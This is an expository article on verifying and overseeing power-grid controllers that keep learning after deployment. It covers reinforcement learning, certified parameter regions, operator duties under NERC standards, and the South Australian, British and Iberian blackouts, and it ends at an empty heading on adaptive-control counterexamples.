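# Assuring Power-Grid Controllers That Keep Learning in Service

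## Grid control, online learning and what operators must be able to do

A learning grid controller is a device or program that automatically adjusts equipment on an electricity network and keeps changing its own decision rule after installation, using data it gathers in service. For most controllers on today's grids, engineers choose the settings, test them and change them by hand. Researchers and some grid companies want controllers that learn because the grid keeps changing. But once a controller changes, the tests and proofs that justified installing it may no longer apply, and operators may no longer be able to predict what it will do. Specialists disagree about whether mathematical guarantees are enough to address these problems or whether operators must also understand each change.

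### The quantities that must stay within limits

Alternating current cycles at a steady frequency, which is 50 times per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When consumers draw more power than generators produce, the extra energy comes from the generators' spinning mass, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole connected system. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that do not add spinning mass in the same way, so frequency changes faster as they replace conventional plant. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a paper on automating grid operation, describes the timescale as shrinking from seconds to hundreds of milliseconds.

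Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place. Engineers often express it in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.00 p.u. is nominal. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one voltage-control method that counts departures of more than 0.05 p.u. as violations. The main means of controlling voltage is reactive power. This is the part of the power in an alternating-current system that swings back and forth between sources and the magnetic and electric fields of equipment without delivering net energy. Injecting reactive power at a point raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so voltage control is largely local.

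Each line can carry only so much current, because current heats the conductor. A sustained overload can damage the line or force it out of service. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of such failures can black out a region. Operators therefore plan for contingencies, meaning the sudden loss of a line, a generator or some other component. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on automated decision-making, points out that operators must match supply to demand, keep flows and voltages within their limits, and ensure the system remains stable after any credible contingency, rather than optimise for the average day.

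### Layers of control

The fastest layer is protection. Relays beside the equipment detect a short circuit and open a circuit breaker within tens of milliseconds, using thresholds engineers set in advance. Over the following seconds, governors at the power stations raise or lower turbine output as frequency changes, and voltage regulators adjust the reactive power that generators supply. Software in the control centre works over minutes. It collects measurements, works out the grid's voltages, flows and switch positions, simulates losing components one at a time, and calculates new targets for generators. Operators work over minutes to hours, choosing which lines to switch, which generators to call on and, in the worst case, which customers to disconnect.

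Learning could be used at several of these levels. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, surveys applications from frequency regulation to demand management and finds that their safety requirements differ. The layered structure also offers a way to contain a learning program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) starts from the observation that people already reason at a strategic level while protection and feasibility checks enforce physical limits beneath them.

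### What operators answer for

An operator is the person in a control room with the authority and duty to keep the grid within limits. In North America, mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) set out much of that duty. One of them, *TOP-001-6*, covers transmission, the high-voltage part of the grid. It requires each company that operates a transmission system to act to maintain reliability, monitor its equipment, and start its operating plan when monitoring reveals that a limit has been breached. It also caps how long the company may exceed any limit whose breach could bring down the grid across a wide area.

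The same standard requires the company to ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes and to keep evidence of this. The assessment covers present conditions and those that would follow a contingency. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes it in *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) as a human assessment of what the control-centre software reports. The duty still applies when the software fails, and NERC guidance on an earlier version of the standard includes examples of how to complete the assessment after the complete loss of the energy management system, the control centre's main computer system.

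To judge what would happen after the loss of a line, an operator has to know how the automatic equipment will respond. If a learning controller's policy has changed since engineers last modelled it, the simulation no longer represents the controller in service. TOP-001-6 requires companies to monitor the status of remedial action schemes, which automatically switch equipment when particular conditions arise, and to give operators authority over planned outages and maintenance of control equipment. None of its requirements addresses a controller that changes its own settings between assessments.

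### Policies and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn measurements into actions. It can be a one-line formula or a neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Those numbers are the policy's parameters, which engineers write together as θ.

Reinforcement learning finds good parameters through trial and feedback. As Chen, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making and Control in Power Systems*, set it out, the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It then observes the next state, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a policy with the highest expected value of

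r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One family of methods estimates how this total, J(θ), would respond to a small change in each parameter and then moves all of them a short way in the improving direction: θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), with η the size of the step. In a controller already in service, every such step is an update. It may alter every number in the network slightly, and reading the numbers would not show an operator what had changed in the controller's behaviour.

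*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, describes an agent that acts every five minutes in a simulated grid, typically for a month. Its reward has a constant part for keeping the grid running, with weight 1.0, and two parts with weight 0.5 each, one for line loading and disconnections and one for the cost of changing generators' output. This sum has to represent everything the designers want, so an agent trained on it will accept a small overload to save money whenever doing so increases the total reward.

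Learning by trial also means trying actions whose results are uncertain. On a live grid, some of those actions could overload a line, so developers usually train controllers in a simulator. Training on real equipment is rare, and Su and colleagues find examples mainly in low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings. They add that it is easy to restrict each action to a permitted range but hard to ensure that the resulting state of the grid is safe, because voltages and flows respond nonlinearly to actions.

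### Four kinds of controller

Controllers differ in how much of the policy can change after installation, and how often. A controller with fixed settings still responds to grid measurements, but the rule that turns those measurements into outputs changes only when an engineer changes it. A neural network also belongs in this category if its developers froze its parameters before installation.

Other controllers adjust a few of their own parameters. An algorithm estimates some property of the grid from recent measurements and recalculates, say, two or three gains (the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts) within a structure that engineers have chosen. Control engineers call this adaptive control, and it predates the current interest in neural networks by decades.

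Periodic retraining replaces the whole policy at intervals. A new version learns from recent data while the old one stays in control, which leaves time for testing between versions. A voltage-control agent in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, for example, is retrained twice a week. Software companies run the same cycle much faster. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper arguing for learning in service, describes a code-completion tool, Cursor Tab, that takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

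In continuous learning, the parameters change as data arrive, so no finished version can be tested before it acts. Behdin and colleagues cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes. Lyft's engineers wrote that such an algorithm is difficult to trust, and they ran extensive live experiments before using it everywhere. "Online learning" here covers both periodic retraining and continuous learning, whereas Chen and colleagues use "online" only for methods that act and update at the same time.

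### Why fixed settings go stale

Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the best fixed policy may not stay the best, and each applies to power grids. The controller's own actions change its surroundings, as when batteries respond to a new pattern of prices. Equipment ages and the mix of generation shifts. Goals change when regulators tighten a limit. Situations also arise that never occurred in training. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine-learning models need continuous tuning because the grid is evolving, sometimes very fast. However, ERCOT currently uses machine learning for forecasting and detecting market anomalies, so its experience shows that models age but doesn't settle whether controllers should retrain themselves.

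Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning only where a reward signal remains available after deployment, a condition that a grid only partly meets. They accept that a fixed policy is enough where training can cover everything that matters. A grid supplies plenty of measurements on ordinary days but very few of major disturbances, which are what operators most need the controller to handle. A policy can improve on the common cases while getting worse at a rare one. Mistakes are also more serious on a grid than in programming, where a bad code suggestion wastes a moment of the programmer's time. This difference helps explain why *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* describes deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) as "virtually non-existent" in real control rooms.

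### The verification problem

Let S(θ, D) be the claim that a policy with parameters θ keeps the grid within stated limits in every condition in a set D. Before installation, engineers gather evidence for S(θ₀, D), where θ₀ are the parameters at that time. By a later time t, learning has changed the parameters to θₜ, so the evidence must now support S(θₜ, D). The original evidence does so only if it holds for every θ in some set T and no update can take the parameters outside T. Otherwise, someone must renew the evidence at each update.

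For example, suppose a controller measures the voltage deviation e at regular intervals and each time changes its reactive power by −k·e, where the gain k is the only number that learning adjusts. If each unit of reactive power raises the voltage by x, the next deviation is (1 − xk)·e, which shrinks only if xk lies between 0 and 2. With x = 0.5, a controller tested at k = 2 removes the deviation in a single step. If learning later moves k to 5, each deviation returns one and a half times as large with the opposite sign, so the voltage swings keep growing. The test at k = 2 does not reveal this problem. But deviations shrink for every k between 0 and 4, so a learning rule confined to that range needs no further test while x stays the same.

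Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, formulate the first option in general terms. They look for a connected region of parameter space around θ₀ in which every point provably meets a specification, and they project any proposed update back into it. If the original policy meets the specification, a region containing only θ₀ qualifies but allows no learning, so they look for the largest region they can certify. Their guarantee bounds a score averaged over a data distribution. This suits the image and text classifiers they tested better than it suits a grid, where the average can be good even if one contingency causes a blackout.

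Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, come closer to what a grid would need. They list every state in which some action is unsafe, then certify a box of parameters within which the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state. After each learning step, they clip the parameters to that box. They have tested this only in small simulated board worlds, where listing the states is feasible. Voltages and flows in a power system vary continuously, so engineers would have to divide their ranges into cells before they could make such a list.

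Renewing the evidence places no advance restriction on what the controller learns, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues regard complete re-validation as often impractical because of its cost and delay. Parts of an old proof can sometimes be reused. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) store a set of possible values for each layer of a network when they first verify it. After a small update, they check layer by layer that the new parameters still map each stored set into the next. If every check passes, the original conclusion still holds. On a one-tenth-scale self-driving vehicle, this kind of reuse cut the proof time to as little as 0.16 percent of the original. The method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), applied to a car's cruise control, analyses the physical system once and reuses the result to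 check each retrained network. For one retrained network, the proof did not cover a region of conditions, which a backup emergency-braking controller could handle.

Both routes also depend on D. In the voltage example, the loss of a nearby line can make the voltage more sensitive to reactive power. If this raises x from 0.5 to 0.8, the safe range for k shrinks to values below 2.5, and a controller with k = 3 becomes unstable even though nobody has updated it. Freezing a policy therefore does not preserve its safety assurance when the grid changes, and neither does confining updates to a region that engineers certified for last year's network. The guarantee in *SafeAdapt* covers only the original task.

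### When people can follow an update

A person can review an update before it takes control, monitor the controller while the new version acts, or audit the record afterwards. A reviewer needs a finished version and a comparison with the old one, perhaps from shadow operation, in which the new version runs on live data without acting. An operator monitoring the controller needs a display that can be read in time to intervene. For an audit, the company needs to know which version was in control at each moment and what it measured. In its discussion of AI in grid security, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) recommends tracking model versions and the quality of input data for such purposes. How much operators can learn from any of this is a question for human-factors research.

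Operators cannot supervise a fast controller's actions as they happen. A controller that acts every five minutes takes six actions between two mandatory assessments, so an operator can look at each one. A controller that acts every 100 milliseconds takes 18,000. By the time an alarm has appeared and someone has read it, the controller has acted dozens more times and the disturbance may be over. The operator can still switch to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have already approved, but only after reviewing what has just happened.

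When a sub-second controller learns by periodic retraining, people can examine each version before deployment. One that learns continuously has no separate versions to examine, so reviewers can approve only the learning rule and the range within which the parameters may move. The safety case then has to rest on a proof that covers the entire range.

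## Three power failures and what operators knew about the controllers

None of the three power failures involved a learning controller. The equipment followed rules that people had chosen and that did not change during the events. But in each case operators were missing part of the information about how automatic equipment would behave, and a controller that changes itself could create the same kind of gap after any update. The failures also help to show whether operators needed controllers they could understand, or whether better models, tests and settings would have been enough.

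### South Australia, 28 September 2016

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three high-voltage lines in South Australia. The resulting short circuits made the voltage dip six times in about 90 seconds, and then the whole state, with some 850,000 customers, lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system in the east and south-east of the country. Its report *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) attributes the collapse to a setting in the control software of wind turbines.

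A short circuit pulls the voltage down over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate it, which took 80 to 120 milliseconds in this case. Generators have to stay connected through such a dip, an ability called fault ride-through. When the voltage at a wind turbine's terminals falls below a threshold of 80 to 90 percent of normal, its controller suspends normal operation and starts a sequence meant to keep the turbine connected and help the voltage recover. The turbines could withstand each of the six dips on its own.

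At most of the farms, however, the software also counted the dips. A protection function stopped or disconnected any turbine that went into ride-through mode more than a set number of times within a set period. Manufacturers included this limit because repeated dips strain the drive train and tower, and heat the resistors that absorb surplus energy. The limit was two times in two minutes at five farms, and five times in 30 minutes at three others. The Waterloo wind farm went into ride-through mode six times and kept running because its limit was 10.

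The first five farms began to shut down at 16:18:08.8, after their turbines registered a third dip. The other three followed at 16:18:15.1. In under seven seconds, nine farms lost a total of 456 MW, in a state that had been using 1,826 MW. The limits on repeated dips accounted for about 350 MW of the loss. The ninth farm, Mt Millar, dropped about 65 MW because its turbines supply no current during a dip and recover slowly afterwards. High winds and other protection removed roughly 40 MW more.

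More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to replace the lost generation. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm dropped out, a protection system disconnected the overloaded link between the states, cutting about 900 MW of supply. Frequency then fell at around 6 Hz per second. An automatic scheme for disconnecting customers could handle falls of up to about 3 Hz per second, and the state lost power within a second of losing the link.

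AEMO had not known the limits existed. The wind-farm models in its simulations did not include them, and nobody had reported a case of repeated dips stopping a wind farm. Its usual tests would probably not have found them either. Deliberately short-circuiting a line to see how a power station reacts puts the grid at risk, so engineers mostly wait for real faults and compare the recordings with their simulations. In the simulations, they typically study the faults that produce the deepest dips and last the longest, but a test of one dip does not reveal a limit on the number of dips.

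Some of the owners did not know about the limit either. *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd* (Besanko, 2022), a Federal Court judgment about four of the farms, records as agreed facts that the turbine supplier, Suzlon, had designed and applied the limit and that the owners learned of it only after the blackout. Neither AEMO nor the local transmission company had given the written approval that the rules required, and the judge imposed penalties totalling A$3.5 million. However, no standard for these farms set the number of dips they had to survive. After AEMO's report, the owner, AGL, had maintained that its wind farms performed as designed and met their standards.

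White (2020), in *Australian Energy Regulator v Snowtown Wind Farm Stage 2 Pty Ltd*, explained why an undisclosed setting matters to grid operators. When AEMO calculates how heavily it can safely load the system, the rules require it to assume that generators meet their performance standards unless it learns otherwise. At Snowtown, 34 of the 37 turbines in service shut down at the sixth dip. The company accepted a A$1 million penalty for using unapproved settings, but did not admit that this breach caused the shutdown. In a third case, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Generator slapped with $1.1 million in penalties*, the same judge criticised the owner, Pacific Hydro, for making no assessment of its turbines that might have revealed the factory settings.

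The controller's limit, "stop at the third dip in two minutes", was easy to understand, but AEMO did not know about it before the blackout. There is good evidence that AEMO could have used this information. From 3 October 2016, five days after the blackout, it treated the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as an event it had to plan for, and it capped their output until the owners raised the limits. Its operators could have taken the same precaution before the storm if they had known about the limit.

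AEMO's simulations also suggest that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the limits had not cut the farms' output, even after losing a fourth line and another 200 MW of wind generation. AEMO could not rule out that later storm damage would have caused a blackout anyway.

Inattention to the weather is a rival explanation. In its *Fact sheet* on its investigation, the Australian Energy Regulator found that AEMO had failed to take all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions. AEMO had assessed the risk at 8:30 that morning and did not revisit its decision when forecasters raised the expected gusts from 120 to 140 km/h. AEMO later calculated that preparing for the loss of six vulnerable lines would still not have prevented the collapse. It was judging its own conduct, but the result fits the sequence of events, because operators who prepared for broken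 lines with a model that omitted the limit would still have expected the wind farms to keep running.

Changing the setting did more than disclosure could have. The five farms with a limit of two dips raised it to at least six dips in two minutes, and the three with a limit of five raised it to 20. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the grid within two seconds, and every farm in the first group that was running stayed connected. According to AEMO, the old limits would likely have stopped some or all of their turbines.

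### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley, north of London. About 500 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, and the gas-fired power station at Little Barford lost 641 MW, a total of nearly 1,900 MW. These figures come from a technical report by National Grid ESO, the company that then balanced Britain's supply and demand, as reported in the consultancy TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. The energy regulator, Ofgem, concluded in its *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* that the combined losses had cut off more than a million consumers.

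Power returned to all of them within 45 minutes, but rail delays continued for two days. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a report by the energy emergencies committee E3C, attributes the wider disruption to automatic safety systems that reacted to the changes in frequency and voltage, and to problems with back-up supplies. Individual service providers controlled those systems, not the operators balancing the grid.

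The energy blog Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019) quotes Ørsted, the owner of Hornsea One, on how the wind farm responded. According to Ørsted, the farm at first injected reactive power and brought the voltage back to normal, as intended. Over the next few hundred milliseconds, it reduced its active power (the part that delivers energy) to cope with the voltage dip, and its balance of reactive power changed. An oscillation then developed below the grid's normal frequency of 50 Hz, and protection systems disconnected most of the turbines. Ørsted blamed an "insufficiently damped electrical resonance".

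Damping is the rate at which an oscillation dies away. In a simple case, its size after t seconds is

A·e^(−σt),

where A is the starting size and σ measures the damping. With σ = 10, only 5 percent of the swing remains after 0.3 seconds. With σ = 1, 74 percent remains, and protection may act before the equipment settles. If σ is negative, the swing grows. The value depends on the cables, the transformers and the strength of the surrounding grid as well as on the controller. Someone could therefore understand every line of the control software and still not know whether the wind farm would be stable. Answering that takes a calculation or simulation of the controller and the network together.

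Ørsted had carried out such modelling before 9 August, and it had shown problems with the voltage control system when the farm ran at its full capacity of 1,200 MW, according to *Blackout investigation* in the trade publication Current±. Ørsted did not share these findings with National Grid ESO at the time. It had scheduled a software update for 13 August to fix the problem, but installed it on 10 August, the day after the power failure.

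The operators lacked a specific warning that the controller might fail at high output. With one, they could have asked Ørsted to limit the farm's output until the update, or held more generation in reserve. They might not have done either, because the modelling concerned operation at full capacity and would not necessarily have predicted a failure in that afternoon's conditions. An on-screen explanation of the controller could not have helped once lightning had struck, because the turbines were disconnecting within a fraction of a second.

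National Grid ESO also lacked simpler information. Ørsted did not tell it that the farm had lost 737 MW, and briefly began restarting two sections without coordinating with it. Operators trying to restore the balance need to know what a power station is doing, even if they don't understand why.

This failure supports the case for better testing more than the case for readability. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* notes that the Grid Code, the technical rules for Britain's transmission system, already required generators to stay connected during such faults. Hornsea One's operator acknowledged that it had not met this requirement. According to the same article, at least one source of supply fails on most days, so the rule matters chiefly because it stops a single fault from disconnecting several sources at once.

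Ørsted already knew of a weakness in its controller software when the power failed, four days before the planned fix. This complicates any argument for leaving controllers alone. Delaying an update gives engineers more time to test it, but it also prolongs the use of a controller they may already know is faulty.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. It was the first blackout in continental Europe in which rising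 voltage and disconnecting generators formed part of the same cascade.

The trade magazine POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's report:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation, at 0.2 Hz, sets distant parts of the European grid swinging against each other |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
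| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

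Operators in Spain and France responded to the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting transmission lines within Spain. These measures calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is energised and consumes it when carrying a large current, so the lines consumed less after exports fell, and the reconnected lines produced more. By 12:32, the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV).

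Many renewable plants then made the voltage worse by following their normal rule. They operated at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept reactive power in constant proportion to active power. For a plant absorbing reactive power, the rule is

Q = P·tan φ,

where Q is the reactive power absorbed, P is the active power delivered and φ is a fixed angle. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it delivers. If plants with this setting reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less. Voltage rises, although nothing in the rule responds to voltage.

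A plant in voltage-control mode absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, up to the limit of its equipment. It follows a rule such as Q = k(V − V₀), where Q is the reactive power absorbed, V the measured voltage, V₀ the target and k a positive gain. Under fixed power factors, each plant disconnection on 28 April removed some absorption and raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Voltages passed 435 kV, almost 9 percent above the network's nominal 400 kV, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

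The operators had about 29 minutes between the first oscillation and the final rise in voltage, including ten calm minutes just before the rise. After 12:32:00, they had 57 seconds until the transformer near Granada disconnected and 79 seconds until the two countries began to lose synchronism. The losses near Badajoz came only three seconds before synchronism began to fail. The whole sequence lasted about as long as the 30 minutes that North American rules allow between Real-time Assessments. Any human judgement that could have prevented the blackout had to come before 12:32, while conditions seemed to be improving.

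The operators' controls were too slow for what followed. According to pv magazine, people connected and disconnected important voltage-control equipment by hand. The operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Several conventional generators delivered less than 75 percent of the reactive power that the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, requested at critical moments.

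Fixed-power-factor control is one of the simplest rules a generator can follow, and one equation describes it completely, so a clearer description would have added little. The hard part was predicting what many such plants would do together as their output fell and the voltage rose. An operator who can explain each controller may still be unable to add up their effects, so in the minutes before 12:32 operators needed a simulation of the whole grid and a measurement of the remaining reactive reserve. The panel's recommendations follow this reasoning and include better real-time visibility, more reactive power resources and a move from fixed power factors to active voltage control.

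The operators did not know about some behaviour, though. Many renewable plants disconnected before voltage reached the thresholds specified for their connection points, and some had protection settings below the regulatory limits. As in South Australia, the grid company could not have predicted the cascade correctly from the documents describing its generators. Even the investigators could not explain every disconnection, partly because several owners lacked fault records.

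The parties still dispute how much of the blame belongs to the generators. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, who heads Aelec, the association of Spain's large utilities, argues that Red Eléctrica had scheduled the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional machines that turn in step with the grid and can help control voltage). She also accuses the company of ignoring earlier alerts about voltage control. Aelec's members have an interest in blaming Red Eléctrica, which denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

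The panel's account supports neither side completely. The panel's leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian companies unaffected by the blackout, although Red Eléctrica also had a representative on it. If Serrano is right, scheduling more conventional generation the day before would have helped more than any explanation of the controllers on the day.

### One setting on many machines

A grid can usually survive the failure of one power station. South Australia lost so much generation so quickly because hundreds of turbines at different farms had similar limits and experienced the same dips. AEMO calls this a "type" risk. Manufacturers build each model in large numbers, so one feature or fault can disconnect many small generators at once. AEMO recommended considering a new procedure for finding and managing such risks. A learning controller could create the same risk if its developer sent each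 new version to thousands of inverters. Installing an update on a few devices first would reveal some faults, but a fault that appears only after several voltage dips might remain hidden until a storm.

Gas and coal generators have had the same problem as wind turbines. In the Parliament of South Australia (2017), the state's treasurer quoted the head of AEMO as saying that they had also failed to ride through disturbances, in 2003, 2004 and March 2017, and that "complex software control systems" were the common element. This explanation seems too broad, because AEMO's own investigators wrote that conventional generators rely on their physical properties to ride through disturbances, whereas wind turbines and solar inverters depend on software. Still, the older failures show that if conventional machines replaced new software, operators would still need to test what happens during a fault.

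An owner's disclosures would be harder to keep up to date if the controller kept learning. The Hallett wind farms operated with the same undisclosed limit from at least August 2013 until after the blackout in September 2016, so one accurate sentence would have kept AEMO informed for more than three years. A controller retrained twice a week would have more than 300 versions in that time. If its inputs included recent voltage dips, it could also learn something like the turbines' limit without anyone choosing it, and the owner would have no setting to report.

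Readable rules could help engineers notice such a change, provided the rules described what the controller does after repeated faults. Engineers could also test for it by replaying the six South Australian voltage dips to each new version before it takes control. They would have to test the actual control software, because the models that AEMO relied on in 2016 would have passed.

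## Self-tuning stabilisers on generators

Slow power swings like those that preceded the blackout in Spain and Portugal are a familiar problem on large grids. Since the 1980s, researchers and at least one manufacturer have built learning controllers to damp them. These self-tuning stabilisers repeatedly estimate how a generator responds and recalculate their settings from the result. They are a useful early case because theorists had proved closely related algorithms stable before other researchers found ordinary conditions in which those algorithms failed.

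### How a stabiliser damps a swing

Generators on the same alternating-current grid turn in step. A rotor that gets slightly ahead of the others delivers more electrical power, which slows it down, and one that falls behind delivers less and speeds up. The rotor therefore behaves like a weight on a spring, overshooting and oscillating after a disturbance.

The rotor's speed ω, as a fraction of its nominal value, follows

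2H·dω/dt = Pm − Pe,

where Pm is the mechanical power from the turbine, Pe is the electrical power delivered (both as fractions of the generator's rating) and H measures the inertia in seconds. The spring effect comes from the part of Pe that depends on the rotor's angle. If Pe also rises by D times any excess speed, the swing shrinks in proportion to e^(−Dt/4H). With H = 4 seconds and D = 1, it takes about 11 seconds to halve. With D = 8, it takes 1.4 seconds.

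A power system stabiliser increases D. A direct current called the excitation flows through the generator's rotor winding and creates the magnetic field. An automatic voltage regulator adjusts this current to hold the voltage at its target. The stabiliser adds a small signal to the target so that the generator delivers slightly more power when it turns too fast and slightly less when it turns too slowly. The signal must be timed to allow for the delay while the field builds up, because a correction that arrives half a cycle late makes the swing larger.

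Engineers set a conventional stabiliser to compensate for this delay at one operating point, but the delay and the strength of the response change with the generator's output and with the grid around it. Two engineers at the equipment manufacturer ABB wrote in ABB Review (1999) that calculating the settings is difficult and unreliable, mainly because nobody knows the grid's properties precisely. Engineers therefore often find settings by trial, and those settings suit the grid as it was that day.

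### One cycle of self-tuning

ABB and the University of Calgary developed a stabiliser that does this tuning itself. At each step it determines the difference between electrical and mechanical power, which drives the swing. Sensors often cannot measure mechanical power directly, so the device estimates it from the frequency and a model of the rotating mass.

It then updates a small model of the generator and grid. ABB's engineers state that an accurate description needs a system of at least the ninth order, meaning one with nine internal quantities that change over time. They used a third-order model because the larger one would have taken too much computing time. Such a model can take the form

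y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + a₃y(t−3) + b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + b₃u(t−3),

where y is the measured power difference and u is the stabiliser's own output. The six coefficients are what the device learns.

Recursive least squares is a standard way of learning them. Write φ(t) for the list of six past values on the right, θ̂ for the current estimates of the coefficients, and φᵀθ̂ for the sum of their products, which is the model's prediction. Each new measurement leads to three calculations:

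K(t) = C(t−1)φ(t) / [λ + φ(t)ᵀC(t−1)φ(t)]

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + K(t)·[y(t) − φ(t)ᵀθ̂(t−1)]

C(t) = [C(t−1) − K(t)φ(t)ᵀC(t−1)] / λ

The second line moves the estimates in proportion to the prediction error, and K sets how far they move. K depends on the covariance C, a six-by-six table that represents how uncertain the coefficients are. The forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, gives old data less weight so that the model can follow a changing grid. With λ = 0.99, a measurement from 100 steps ago has 37 percent of the weight of a new one.

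The last step recomputes the control. Each pole of the model is a number p by which a swing is multiplied at each time step, so the swing dies away if every pole is smaller than 1 in size. A pole-shifting controller chooses its feedback to change each pole p to αp, with α below 1. At 20 time steps a second, a swing with a pole of size 0.98 shrinks to 67 percent of its original size after one second, or to 8 percent if the controller uses α = 0.9.

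This calculation treats the estimated coefficients as correct, so an error in the model passes directly into the control. The feedback rule also changes at every step, which makes this continuous learning. An early design, described in Cheng's 1986 Calgary thesis *A Self-tuning power system stabilizer*, ran identification and control at different rates so that a microcomputer could issue control signals faster.

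### What happens when the grid is quiet

Forgetting works as long as new information replaces what the estimator discards, but a quiet grid supplies too little. If power hardly varies, φ and K are close to zero and the estimates barely change. But the third calculation still divides C by λ at every step. With λ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, C grows by a factor of 0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 152, over 500 steps, which take 25 seconds.

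For example, in a model with one coefficient, C and K both settle at 0.01 while φ has size 1, so a prediction error of 0.5 moves the coefficient by 0.005. After 500 quiet steps, C has grown to 1.52. The next measurement of size 1 gives K = 0.61, and the same error moves the coefficient by 0.30, about 60 times as far. If a short circuit caused the error, the estimator has fitted the model to an event that the model cannot describe, and the controller immediately acts on the new coefficient.

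In practice φ never reaches exactly zero. Small fluctuations limit the growth, but the estimator then fits the fluctuations. The data may also determine some combinations of the six coefficients well and leave others to drift. A good stabiliser makes this worse because it keeps the power steady, which removes the variation it learns from.

A condition called persistent excitation prevents this. It requires the signals to keep varying in enough different ways to determine all the coefficients. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), the control theorist Brian Anderson showed that without this condition, several widely used estimation algorithms can produce bursting, in which the system's variables suddenly grow and then subside.

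The subsiding is easiest to see in an example from *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, by the Swedish control engineer Åström. The real process is y(t+1) = θy(t) + c + u(t), with θ = 1.5, but the controller's model omits the constant c. The controller aims for y = 1 by setting u(t) = 1 − θ̂y(t), where θ̂ is its estimate of θ. When c = 0.9, the output settles at exactly 1, but θ̂ settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5. Each small deviation in the output is then multiplied by θ − θ̂ = −0.9 at every step, so it changes sign and shrinks by only 10%.

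With Åström's learning settings, that resting point becomes unstable once c exceeds about 0.95. Deviations grow, and the larger outputs let the estimator find the true value of θ. As θ̂ falls back towards 1.5, the oscillation dies out. But c now pushes the output off target, so learning slowly raises θ̂ again until the next burst. Between bursts, the controller appears to work well to anyone watching only the output.

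Random noise can have a similar effect without any such cycle. Åström also describes a simple system in which noise enters the coefficients through the learning rule. On average the system returns to rest, but it occasionally makes large excursions. If the noise in the coefficients is strong enough, its variance is infinite. Because the large excursions are only occasional, a week of calm operation is weak evidence that such a system will stay calm.

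### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

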